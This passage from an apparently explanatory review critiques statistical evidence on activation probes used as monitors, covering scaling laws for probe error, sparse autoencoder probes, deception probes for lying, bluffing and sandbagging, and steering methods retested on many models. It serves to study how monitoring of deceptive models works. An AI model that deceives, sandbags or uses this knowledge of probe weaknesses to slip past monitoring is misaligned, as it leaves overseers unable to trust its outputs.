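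The constants don't carry over from base models to post-trained ones either, which matters because deployed monitors are used on post-trained models. Wu and Wei ran the last-token probe on the seven instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, at eight numbers of labels. The laws fitted to the base models overestimated the error in all 56 cases, by 0.084 on average. But the exponent was similar (0.30, against 0.27 for the base models), and after Wu and Wei refitted the size law, it predicted the error of the next instruction-tuned model to within 0.02 in all four tests.

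Some of the variation between families may come from how developers make and count their models. Mistral AI's technical report, *Ministral 3* (2026), describes models of three sizes, all derived from one 24-billion-parameter model. Mistral AI pruned that model to 14 billion parameters and trained the result to imitate the original, then repeated the process to get the 8B and 3B models. The small models inherit much from the large one, which could explain why the error changes so little with size, though nobody has tested this.

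According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the two smallest Gemma 4 models have 2.3 and 4.5 billion "effective" parameters but 5 and 8 billion in total, because of extra embedding tables. Wu and Wei use the totals, and on their fitted line probe error is multiplied by 0.79 with each doubling in parameters. If one refits the probe errors predicted by their line against the effective sizes, the factor becomes about 0.86, the same as for Qwen 2.5. A difference between two model families can therefore depend on which parameter count is used.

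### Lines through two and three points

Wu and Wei write that the size law holds in every family. For OLMo 3 the line is certain to fit, because the family has only two sizes and a line always passes through two points. They leave the column for the largest miss blank in that row. The OLMo 3 data could only have contradicted the direction of the law, and the error does fall with size.

A line fitted to three points leaves one degree of freedom, or one piece of information about how far models scatter around the line. The largest miss for Ministral 3 is only 0.006, but the error itself hardly changes over the family's range, so the standard error is roughly 0.1 on an exponent of 0.10. With one degree of freedom, a 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way, so it runs from about −1 to 1 and rules out almost no plausible exponent.

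Qwen 2.5 has enough sizes to show how much this matters, so Wu and Wei refitted the size law to every run of neighboring Qwen 2.5 sizes, as if each run were a whole family. With two sizes, α ranges from −0.08 to 0.57, and in one pair the larger model has the higher error. With three sizes, α ranges from 0.10 to 0.28, and with four, from 0.17 to 0.25. The exponents of OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 fall inside the ranges for runs with a similar spread of sizes, so for this probe there is no good evidence that either family differs from Qwen 2.5. The exponents of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 fall outside the corresponding ranges, although Gemma 4's might not if its sizes were counted differently.

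An uncertain exponent makes forecasts less reliable the further one extrapolates. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that the uncertainty of a forecast grows with the logarithm of the distance from the fitted range. Exponents of 0.10 and 0.28 both came from the same family. If a model has an error of 0.10, the predicted error for a model ten times larger is 0.079 with the first exponent and 0.052 with the second.

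Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws for the training loss of language models. They fitted only families with at least three models, and found that a single outlier can make a fit to so few models unreliable. They call five models "a safe bet" for reliable predictions. Of the five families in this study, only Qwen 2.5 has at least five sizes.

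The evidence that error falls with size is stronger than the evidence for how fast it falls. With both probes, error falls with size in all 30 combinations of task and family, but these results are not independent. If size had no effect, and each family's error was equally likely to rise on every task or fall on every task, it would fall in all five families with a probability of one in 32. The tasks also overlap, since the sycophancy dataset reuses facts from the true-false dataset, and the three datasets of harmful requests share their requests. The evidence is equivalent to somewhere between five and 30 independent results, and probably well over five, because the seven Qwen 2.5 sizes give much stronger evidence of a trend than two sizes would.

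### What the three seeds cover

Wu and Wei report 90% intervals for most of their constants, computed by bootstrapping over the three probe seeds. A seed determines which training examples the probe gets and, for CC++, their order. Wu and Wei state in the appendix that the intervals reflect only the spread between seeds, but a reader of the tables could easily mistake them for the full uncertainty.

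The interval for α in Qwen 2.5 is 0.205 to 0.225. The ordinary standard error of the fitted line, which reflects how far the seven models scatter around it, is 0.02, which gives a 90% interval of about 0.18 to 0.26, four times as wide. For OLMo 3, the seed bootstrap gives an interval of 0.132 to 0.219, even though there are only two models, and a line fits any two points exactly, so they provide no information about scatter.

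The difference is clearest on the harmful-request dataset. The typical standard deviation between probe seeds there is 0.0003 in AUROC, but one Qwen 2.5 model is 0.012 from the fitted line, 40 times as much. So the models do deviate from the law, and more probe seeds wouldn't change that.

### Predicting models left out of the fit

The study's best evidence comes from predicting the error of larger models. Wu and Wei fitted the size law to the three or more smallest models of a family, then predicted the probe error of the next larger model at the largest number of labels. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases (52 of 72) and within 0.05 in 97%. For comparison, they drew a straight line of error against the logarithm of size through the two largest models in the fit, which was within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

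Predicting probe error on larger models is a harder test than goodness of fit. The size law explains 94% of the variance in the logarithm of the error across the seven Qwen 2.5 models, but a curve with two adjustable constants can follow almost any steady decline. Fitting adjusts those constants to match the models included, but not a model left out. Curves that look alike inside the fitted range can also diverge outside it. For example, a straight line through the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models reaches zero error at about 700 billion parameters.

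In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) trained an image model on increasing amounts of data and fitted curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40. The curves overlapped almost completely on the data used for fitting. An exponent of −0.24 fit best, but −0.40 gave the best predictions for larger amounts of data. Ten times the data would cut the reducible part of the error by 42% under the first exponent and by 60% under the second.

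The straight line is a fairly weak baseline, however. Neighboring sizes often have similar errors, so a forecast of no change can also do well. For true and false statements, the fitted law puts the error at 0.069 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.058 for 72B. A forecast that the 72B model would match the 32B would be off by only 0.011 and would count as correct.

Wu and Wei acknowledge this in an appendix, where they say that such a test must beat the no-change forecast. They count a prediction as correct if it is within 25% of the measured error. The law is correct in 52 of 72 cases, the no-change forecast in 35, and the straight line in 31. The law's median relative error is 19%, compared with 26% for the no-change forecast. So the law improves on the no-change forecast for the next size up, but by less than the comparison with the straight line suggests.

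Its advantage is clearer when extrapolating further. Another test used probe errors on the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models (0.5B, 1.5B and 3B) to predict the errors on all four larger ones, for 11 combinations of probe and task. The table shows how many predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error.

| Model predicted | Size law | No change from 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| 14B | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
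| 32B | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 72B | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

The law is no better than a no-change forecast at 7B, but it holds up at 72B, more than 20 times the size of any model in the fit. A simpler version, a log-log line through just the 1.5B and 3B models, does nearly as well. It gets 13 of the 22 predictions for 32B and 72B right, compared with 15 for the law.

The 72% also applies only to the largest number of labels, where the learning curves have mostly flattened. Over whole curves, from 32 labels up, the share within 0.02 falls to 47% of 702 predictions, which is more relevant for a team with a few thousand labels. These predictions may also be affected by a leak, because Wu and Wei took the √N in the label law from all seven Qwen 2.5 models, including those they later predicted. This seems to have had little effect, since the share was again 47% when they refitted the exponent each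 time without the target model.

*Predict before you train* (2026) is an example of a very strong result. It fitted a scaling law for particle-physics models to 136 combinations of compute budget and model size. The researchers then trained five more models with up to 113 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit, and all five had a loss within 1% of the prediction. Percentages of loss and of probe error aren't directly comparable, and these researchers could train as many models as their budget allowed, while Wu and Wei were limited to the sizes that developers had released.

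### The same six models in the sign test

This test needs model families with at least four sizes, three to fit and one to predict. Only Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 have enough, and they provide six models to predict, four from Qwen 2.5 and the largest from each of the other two. Two probes on six tasks give 12 predictions per model, or 72 in total, so one unusual model could make up to 12 predictions wrong.

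Wu and Wei allow for part of this when they compare the size law with the no-change forecast. They resample the 36 combinations of probe, task and family rather than the 72 individual predictions. The law's lead of 24 percentage points then has a 95% interval from 8 to 39 (p = 0.008). This still treats different tasks on the same models as independent, but it's a reasonable attempt.

Wu and Wei make no such allowance when they test whether the laws can be used to choose the better of the two probes for a larger model. They drew 200 random combinations of model and number of labels across the six datasets. Choosing by the laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of the draws. A fixed rule, which uses the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and CC++ above, did so in 68%. The two methods differed in extra error in 92 draws, and the laws gave the lower extra error in 60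 of them. Wu and Wei's sign test gives p = 0.005, the probability that 92 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 32.

Unlike coin flips, the 92 draws are not independent. The eligible models are the same six, so there are only 36 combinations of model and dataset, and each combination that appears was drawn at least 2.5 times on average. Draws from the same combination tend to succeed or fail together, because the laws predict the number of labels at which CC++ overtakes the last-token probe. If that prediction is too high, the laws can give the wrong choice of probe at several nearby label counts. A single good or bad prediction can therefore be counted several times.

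If the 92 draws carry as much information as 46 independent ones, the equivalent result is 30 wins out of 46, and p rises to about 0.05. If they carry as much as 36, one for each combination of model and dataset, the result is about 24 out of 36, with p around 0.07. The figures of 82% and 68% still describe how the two methods did on these models, but the original p-value overstates how certain the advantage is for other models.

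A more cautious test would average the difference in extra error within each of the six models and then compare the six averages. A two-sided sign test would give p = 0.03 if the laws did better on all six models and p = 0.22 if they did better on five.

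## Small AUROC gains: sparse autoencoder probes and deception probes

Wu and Wei asked how well the same kind of probe works on different models. Many other studies compare different probes on the same model and often report AUROC gains below 0.05. A gain that small can come from a better probe, a weak baseline, or picking the best of several noisy results.

### Probes built on sparse autoencoders

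A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations in a form that people may find easier to interpret. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z. The entries of z are called latents, and nearly all of them are zero for any given input. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as b + Dz, where each latent adds its own fixed direction in proportion to its value. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective, which is to minimize the average of

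‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. Ω(z) penalizes using many or large latents, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers hope each latent will then correspond to one recognizable concept.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder latents are better inputs for a probe than raw activations. For each task, they ranked the latents by how much their average value differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. A probe with a few meaningful inputs should overfit less when labels are scarce or wrong. For example, one latent in Gemma-2-9B responds to mentions of living rooms, and on its own it detects the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.999.

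### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues call their comparison the "quiver of arrows". The quiver is the set of probing methods that a practitioner already has, and the SAE probes are new arrows. On each dataset, the comparison works like this:

1. Fit five ordinary methods to the raw activations (logistic regression, the same after a principal component analysis, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network), trying ten settings of each.
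2. Choose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, and record its AUROC on the test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the set, choose again by validation AUROC, and record the test AUROC of the new choice.
4. Subtract the first test AUROC from the second. This is the gain from having SAE probes available.

Suppose the best baseline has an AUROC of 0.88 on validation data and 0.86 on test data, and an SAE probe has 0.87 and 0.88. Picking the method with the higher validation AUROC selects the baseline, so adding the SAE probe gives a gain of zero. Picking by test AUROC would give a gain of 0.02. If the SAE probe had instead scored 0.89 on validation data and 0.85 on test data, picking by validation AUROC would give a gain of −0.01. Picking by test AUROC can never give a negative gain, so the average gain over many datasets is positive even if the new method adds nothing.

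Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When they chose methods by validation AUROC instead of taking the best test AUROC, they couldn't reliably tell which method would do better, and they concluded that the wins were probably luck.

### Results on 113 datasets

The study used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and covered five conditions:

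| Condition | What varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Quiver |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with altered test examples, such as translations | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

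Under standard conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Kantamneni and colleagues plot the average gains with 95% intervals and find no meaningful improvement in the scarce, imbalanced or noisy conditions. On shifted test data, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One reason is that latents can generalize poorly. For example, the living-room latent's AUROC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were in French.

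The average gain from this method includes a gain of exactly zero for every task where the practitioner doesn't choose an SAE probe. If the 14 chosen SAE probes had each gained 0.02, the average over all 113 tasks would have been only 0.0025. On some tasks, the baseline already scores 1.000, so no improvement is possible. The tasks also aren't all independent, since 21 of them test whether a text contains a particular two-word phrase.

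Some of the study's choices favored SAE probes and others worked against them. Kantamneni and colleagues picked the type of SAE and the number of latents partly by test AUROC on the same tasks, which they acknowledge is a slight leak. They also broke ties in favor of SAE probes, which matters when there are very few training examples because several methods then have perfect validation scores. But they chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A commenter on their blog post objected that some concepts may be easier to read from latents at another layer, and suggested adding every method at several layers to the quiver. The reply was that the point was fair but the change would probably not make a big difference.

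There is much less evidence across models than across tasks. The researchers repeated the core comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no average improvement, though a few tasks showed larger gains than any in Gemma. They also compared eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B and found no significant improvement in newer ones. The study therefore gives strong evidence about two models of similar size, but little evidence about how much the gain varies between models.

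### Stronger baselines and later replies

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using latents from every token in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, so they repeated part of their own study with all tokens. SAE probes had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of tasks with the last token. Taking each latent's highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could weight all the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

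These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 tasks out of 46, although the paper describes a sample of 60. The number of wins fell by only five, from nine to four, and a sign test would give p = 0.06 even if no task changed in the other direction. A fall makes sense because the first comparison was unfair, but its size is uncertain.

Later work mostly agrees with the negative result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of prompts, and gave SAE research a lower priority. Their evidence is not fully independent of the earlier study, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations with known features. Logistic regression on those activations reached an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88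 for the best SAE. Bad labels can't explain this gap, because the features were known. But the logistic regressions had two million activations available, so the comparison didn't test how the methods perform when data is scarce.

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, replied that such evaluations mostly use clean labels and little distribution shift, and may therefore underestimate SAE probes in real use. This criticism is fair for many benchmarks but applies less to these two studies, because both tested shifted data and SAE probes did worse there. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare the negative results with a positive study by Gallifant and colleagues, which used last-token baselines. They conclude that the baseline matters, but that nobody can attribute the whole disagreement to it without matching the model, data and classifier.

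Validation data can be hard to spare when positive examples are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained 13 kinds of probe, four of them on SAE latents, to detect spam and dishonest answers. With one to ten positives, adding many negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam in Gemma-2-9B and by 0.055 for dishonesty in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC. These gains are biased upward if the researchers chose the five by their scores with the added negatives, but there should be little bias if scores with and without them counted equally. On a different spam dataset, the gain was only 0.012.

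### One deception probe or sixteen

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one probe is enough to monitor for the many forms of dishonesty, mainly in Gemma 2 9B IT. It uses a method by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which places the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. It isn't given the last five tokens, so it can't rely on whether the statement ends up true.

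Natarajan and colleagues wrote new instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, bluffing and concealment, along with 34 general variations on "be honest" and "be deceptive". They tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses:

| Probe | How they chose it | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Default instructions from earlier work | 0.689 | |
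| Best single probe | Highest score on 50 held-out examples from each of three datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best probe for each dataset | Highest score on that dataset's test examples | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.032 is free of the worst selection bias, because the researchers did not reuse the 150 validation examples in the test. It is roughly two and a half to four standard errors from zero by Hanley and McNeil's formula, depending on how strongly the two probes' errors are correlated, so it is probably real on these ten datasets.

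The gain of 0.108 answers a different question. Natarajan and colleagues call it a "post-hoc oracle" result, because they looked at the test labels to decide which probe to use on each dataset. Part of it must be selection bias. If 16 probes are equally good, each has a standard error SE, and their errors have a correlation of r, the best of them will on average score too high by

1.77 × SE × √(1 − r)

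The factor 1.77 is the expected maximum of 16 random draws from a standard normal distribution. Most of the ten datasets have between 100 and 300 examples, and the average standard error is about 0.036. If the errors were independent, choosing the best probe would add 0.06 to the measured AUROC gain even if none of the 16 was better than the baseline. But the probes share test examples, and if their errors had a correlation of r = 0.5, the bias would be 0.045.

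The probes are not equally good, however, which makes the bias smaller. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, ten times over, and picked the best probe on one half. It was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick, and the rankings on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.69. That implies a reliability of about 0.82 on the full dataset, so around 18% of the variance between probes' scores is noise. The expected bias shrinks by a factor of √0.18, or 0.43:

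| Correlation between the probes' errors | Bias if all 16 are equally good | Bias with this reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 | 0.028 | 0.012 |

Selection bias therefore probably accounts for 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.108 gain. The bias could be larger on individual datasets. On one where the model doubles down on a lie, the rankings on the two halves correlated at only 0.20, and the reported gain of 0.162 may be too high by 0.04 or more. The split-half test could have shown how large the bias is, because it scored the chosen probe on examples not used to choose it, but Natarajan and colleagues report the probe's rank there rather than its AUROC gain over the baseline.

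Almost a third of the average gain comes from one dataset, in which the model lies under pressure about facts it knows. On that dataset, the best probe has an AUROC of 0.697 and the baseline has 0.374, well below chance. Reversing the baseline's scores would have raised its AUROC to 0.626, so most of the improvement on this dataset comes from getting the direction of the scores right. The average gain over the other nine datasets is 0.084.

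### What the synthetic datasets add

Most of the 0.108 seems to be a real difference between probes, but a developer can benefit from it only by knowing in advance which probe to use. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by generating a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types of deception. They prompted the model to show or avoid a particular behavior, using different wording from the probes' training instructions. The probe for a given type ranked among the top three on that type's dataset for eight of the 16 types and beat the baseline for 12.

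If the match between probe and dataset made no difference, about three of the 16 probes would rank in the top three on their matching dataset. Eight or more would do so by chance about 0.5% of the time, so the probes seem somewhat specific. The evidence that the probes beat the baseline is weaker, since 12 wins out of 16 give p = 0.08 in a sign test. Both calculations treat the types as independent, but six of the probes (including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies) give very similar scores.

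The synthetic datasets also resemble the probes' training data more than the ten main datasets do, because in both the synthetic and the training data a prompt tells the model which kind of deception to use. Natarajan and colleagues say the result confirms that the higher gain can be achieved by choosing probes in advance, but that claim is too strong. A direct test would assign one probe to each of the ten main datasets from its description alone, and then measure the gain. Some of the best probes look easy to guess, though such matches are easier to see once the answer is known. The best probe for lying under pressure was the one for dishonesty under pressure, and the best for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, was the one for concealment.

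Only one part of the study covers a second model. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, layers, training facts and tokens, and found that the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. In the second model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the instructions explained 71.0%. This is good evidence that instructions matter in both models, but the researchers didn't test whether the same instructions work best in both, or whether either gain carries over to the second model.

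### A deception probe moved between model families

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to avoid refitting the probe for each new model. Nyoma ran the same 48 neutral "anchor" prompts through every model, then represented each other activation as a list of its cosine similarities to that model's own 48 anchor activations. The lists have the same length in every model, so a probe trained on one model's lists can score another's. Nyoma also rescaled the numbers within each model, which requires some examples from the new model but not their labels.

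The test used honest answers and lies about 24 facts, with three models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Training a probe on one model and testing it on another gave AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. These six results come from only three models. Each result was significant in a permutation test, but this shows only that the labels are related to the activations, and the relation could have a cause other than deception.

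The prompts are one possible cause. Nyoma used a long role-playing instruction to get lies and short, direct questions to get honest answers, so a probe could score well by detecting the role-play or the length of the prompt. Nyoma addressed the first concern by training on role-play and testing on a bluffing game, or the reverse. When the model family changed too, the mean AUROC was 0.821. The probe is therefore unlikely to rely only on the wording of one template, but both formats are games that ask the model to say something false.

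To control for length, Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts until they were as long as the deceptive ones. Probes still transferred well between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer to and from Phi-3 failed, and the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. That probe still separated the two groups, but it scored the honest prompts as more deceptive, so something about the prompt's form must have a large effect on the score.

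Nyoma reports this and suggests that Phi-3 may be unusually sensitive to the filler. That may be right, since the filler is itself a difference between honest and deceptive prompts. But that difference is also present in the prompts behind the surviving result for Qwen and SmolLM2. After the length control, the claim of transfer across families rests on one pair of small models, and the only other family tested contradicts it.

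### What a perfect score on 12 facts permits

*Rift* also reports a result within one model that looks much stronger. Nyoma trained each probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 12 facts from one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. All six AUROCs were 1.000, on test sets of 12 honest answers and 12 lies each.

If a probe has a true error rate of e, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate compatible with a perfect score, at the usual 5% level, solves (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05. For 24 trials, this rate is 12%. But the honest answer and the lie in each pair concern the same fact, so the trials may not be independent. If each pair counts as one trial, n is 12 and the limit rises to 22%. Even all three subjects together, with 36 facts, would allow an error rate of 8%, and a monitor that got 8% of ordinary conversations wrong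 would be of little use.

An AUROC of 1.000 is also slightly weaker evidence than zero errors. It means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, but one can find that threshold only by looking at the test scores. A threshold fixed beforehand might have misclassified some examples.

A small test also leaves the AUROC itself uncertain. Suppose the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for honest answers and one for lies. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.92 would still get a perfect score about one time in 20 on a test of 12 honest answers and 12 lies. The test therefore can't distinguish a perfect probe from one at 0.92, and two probes whose true AUROCs differ by 0.05 could both score 1.000.

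The usual error bars do not reveal this. If every lie scored higher than every honest answer, the same is true in every bootstrap resample, so the interval runs from 1.000 to 1.000. Hanley and McNeil's formula also fails, since it gives a standard error of zero when the AUROC is 1. With a perfect score, the (1 − e)ⁿ calculation is more informative than either.

Larger test sets would narrow these limits, but only for prompts of the same kind. Nyoma warns that all the lies in this experiment used one role-play template, so the probes may have learned to recognize the template. Testing a thousand more facts in the same two formats would lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.3%, but would not show whether they had.

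### A narrower claim from one model

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) explicitly state the limits of their evidence. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other datasets. The ordinary probe scored 0.706 on reporting insider trading, 0.874 on confirming it, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

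Yoo and Skapars suspected that the probe was relying on features specific to the role-playing data. They used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which activations on that data vary most, then searched for a small subset that would transfer. Starting with no directions, the search repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the target dataset. With about 15 directions, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on insider trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

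This search uses the target's labels, much as the best-probe-per-dataset result of Natarajan and colleagues does, but Yoo and Skapars used five-fold cross-validation, choosing directions on four fifths of the target data and measuring AUROC on the remaining fifth. Their gains therefore avoid the bias from choosing and evaluating directions on the same examples. They still call the result an upper bound, because a developer facing a new kind of deception would have no labels to search with.

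They also tried a method that needs no target labels. A language model read examples from the role-playing data and rated how likely each direction was to be useful elsewhere, and they kept the 19 directions that received the top score twice. AUROC rose by 0.175 to 0.881 for insider trading reports and by 0.056 to 0.662 for sandbagging. The first gain is about 3.5 standard errors from zero even if the two probes' errors are independent. The second is only 1.7 standard errors from zero under that assumption, though a paired test would probably separate it more clearly from zero.

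Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that all their experiments use one model, one layer and one source dataset, and that transfer to other model families is an open question. The source dataset is small, with 59 honest and 172 deceptive responses after they removed the ambiguous ones. Different scenarios would have produced different principal components, and the error bars on the three target datasets don't measure how much the gains depend on the choice of scenarios.

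## Three steering methods retested on up to 36 models

Yoo and Skapars limited their claims to the one model they had tested. Researchers studying steering have taken methods that worked in a handful of models and retested them on a few dozen. Steering changes a model's behavior without retraining it, either by altering its activations while it runs or by changing how the model turns activations into output.

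*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three steering methods. It tested DoLa on ten models, and function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DoLa's main results had come from four sizes of Llama 1, and the original study of function vectors had used five models. The paper concluded that all three methods are extremely brittle.

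### How the three methods work

DoLa changes only the readout. A language model normally turns its last layer's activation into a probability for every possible next token. Applying the same final step to an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens, gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, reasoned that factual knowledge enters the prediction in later layers, so a token whose probability rises late is more likely to be correct. At each step, DoLa finds the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, and scores every token x by

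F(x) = log( q_final(x) / q_early(x) )

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.40 in both the earlier and final layers, while "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The model would normally answer Seattle. DoLa gives Seattle a score of log(1) = 0 and Olympia a score of log(6) = 1.8, so the answer becomes Olympia. To avoid choosing very unlikely tokens this way, DoLa drops any token whose final probability is less than a fraction α of the top token's. Chuang and colleagues set α to 0.1.

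Function vectors and task vectors are both based on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model will usually continue with "slow". Both methods try to store the task in a single vector, which should make the model do the task without examples.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced task vectors in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). A task vector is the last token's activation at one layer when the model reads a prompt with examples. It replaces the last token's activation at the same layer when the model reads a new word without examples.

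Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens:

1. Run the model on many prompts with ten correct examples each, and average every head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with shuffled answers, which hide the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
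3. Add up the averages of the heads with the largest effect. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, Todd and colleagues used ten of the 448 heads.
4. Add this sum to the last token's activation when the model reads a new word without examples.

Across six tasks, such as giving antonyms and capital cities, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only the words the model gets right when given ten examples.

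### Function vectors and task vectors in more models

Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They divided each model's accuracy with the vector by its accuracy with five examples. The table shows how many model-task pairs passed a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
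| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The search for the best function vector covered eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, or 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model. Da Silva and colleagues reported the highest accuracy on the same 50 word pairs they used for the search, so the middle row includes selection bias. With 50 pairs, the measured accuracy of a setting whose true accuracy is 0.80 has a standard error of 0.057. The best of ten such settings would score about 0.86 on average, even if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. If the model scores 0.95 with five examples, a score of 0.86 would pass the 90% mark even though the true accuracy is below it. The bias favors the methods, which makes the negative conclusion safer, but a user who tuned the settings on other data should expect worse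 results than the middle row shows.

The search also tested the idea that a few heads represent the task. A study of GPT-J alone would have strongly supported this idea for the capital-cities task, because a vector built from two heads came close to the best result. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for the same task had little effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512.

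Task vectors were more reliable in large models and worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of this test because of software changes. Post-training helped function vectors on average but tended to hurt task vectors. The 36 models include base and post-trained versions of the same model, so the effective number of models is probably closer to 14, the number of families, than to 36.

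### The scoring error in DoLa

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa partly on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has two metrics, MC1 and MC2. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model scores the one correct option highest. MC2 is the share of the total probability that the model assigns to correct options when a question has several.

An option's score is normally the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Chuang and colleagues summed the values of F instead, without first converting them back into probabilities. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token normally lowers an option's score. Da Silva and colleagues found that the values of F were all positive, so each extra token raised the score. An option with ten tokens at 1.0 each would beat one with five at 1.5 each, by 10 to 7.5. Favoring longer options helps on TruthfulQA whenever the correct answer is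 the longest.

The correction lowered DoLa's MC2 score for Llama 1 7B from 0.64 to 0.52, which cut its gain over the 0.41 baseline from 0.23 to 0.11. The MC1 score stayed at 0.32, but with a different α.

Da Silva and colleagues also ran a null control that compared no layers. They made all the final layer's scores positive and added 20 to each. This raised MC2 in all ten models, by 0.05 to 0.21.

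With the original scoring, DoLa raises MC2 in eight of the ten models in the retest, so testing more models would not have exposed the error. The results would have looked like good evidence that DoLa generalizes. Da Silva and colleagues couldn't repeat the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, the source of the headline gain of 12 to 17 percentage points, because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 judge it needs. The scoring error shouldn't affect that result much, since converting F into probabilities doesn't change which token has the highest score.

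### One column, two intervals

The table shows the corrected MC1 scores, with the best DoLa settings for each model.

| Model | Baseline | DoLa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | +0.03 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
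| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
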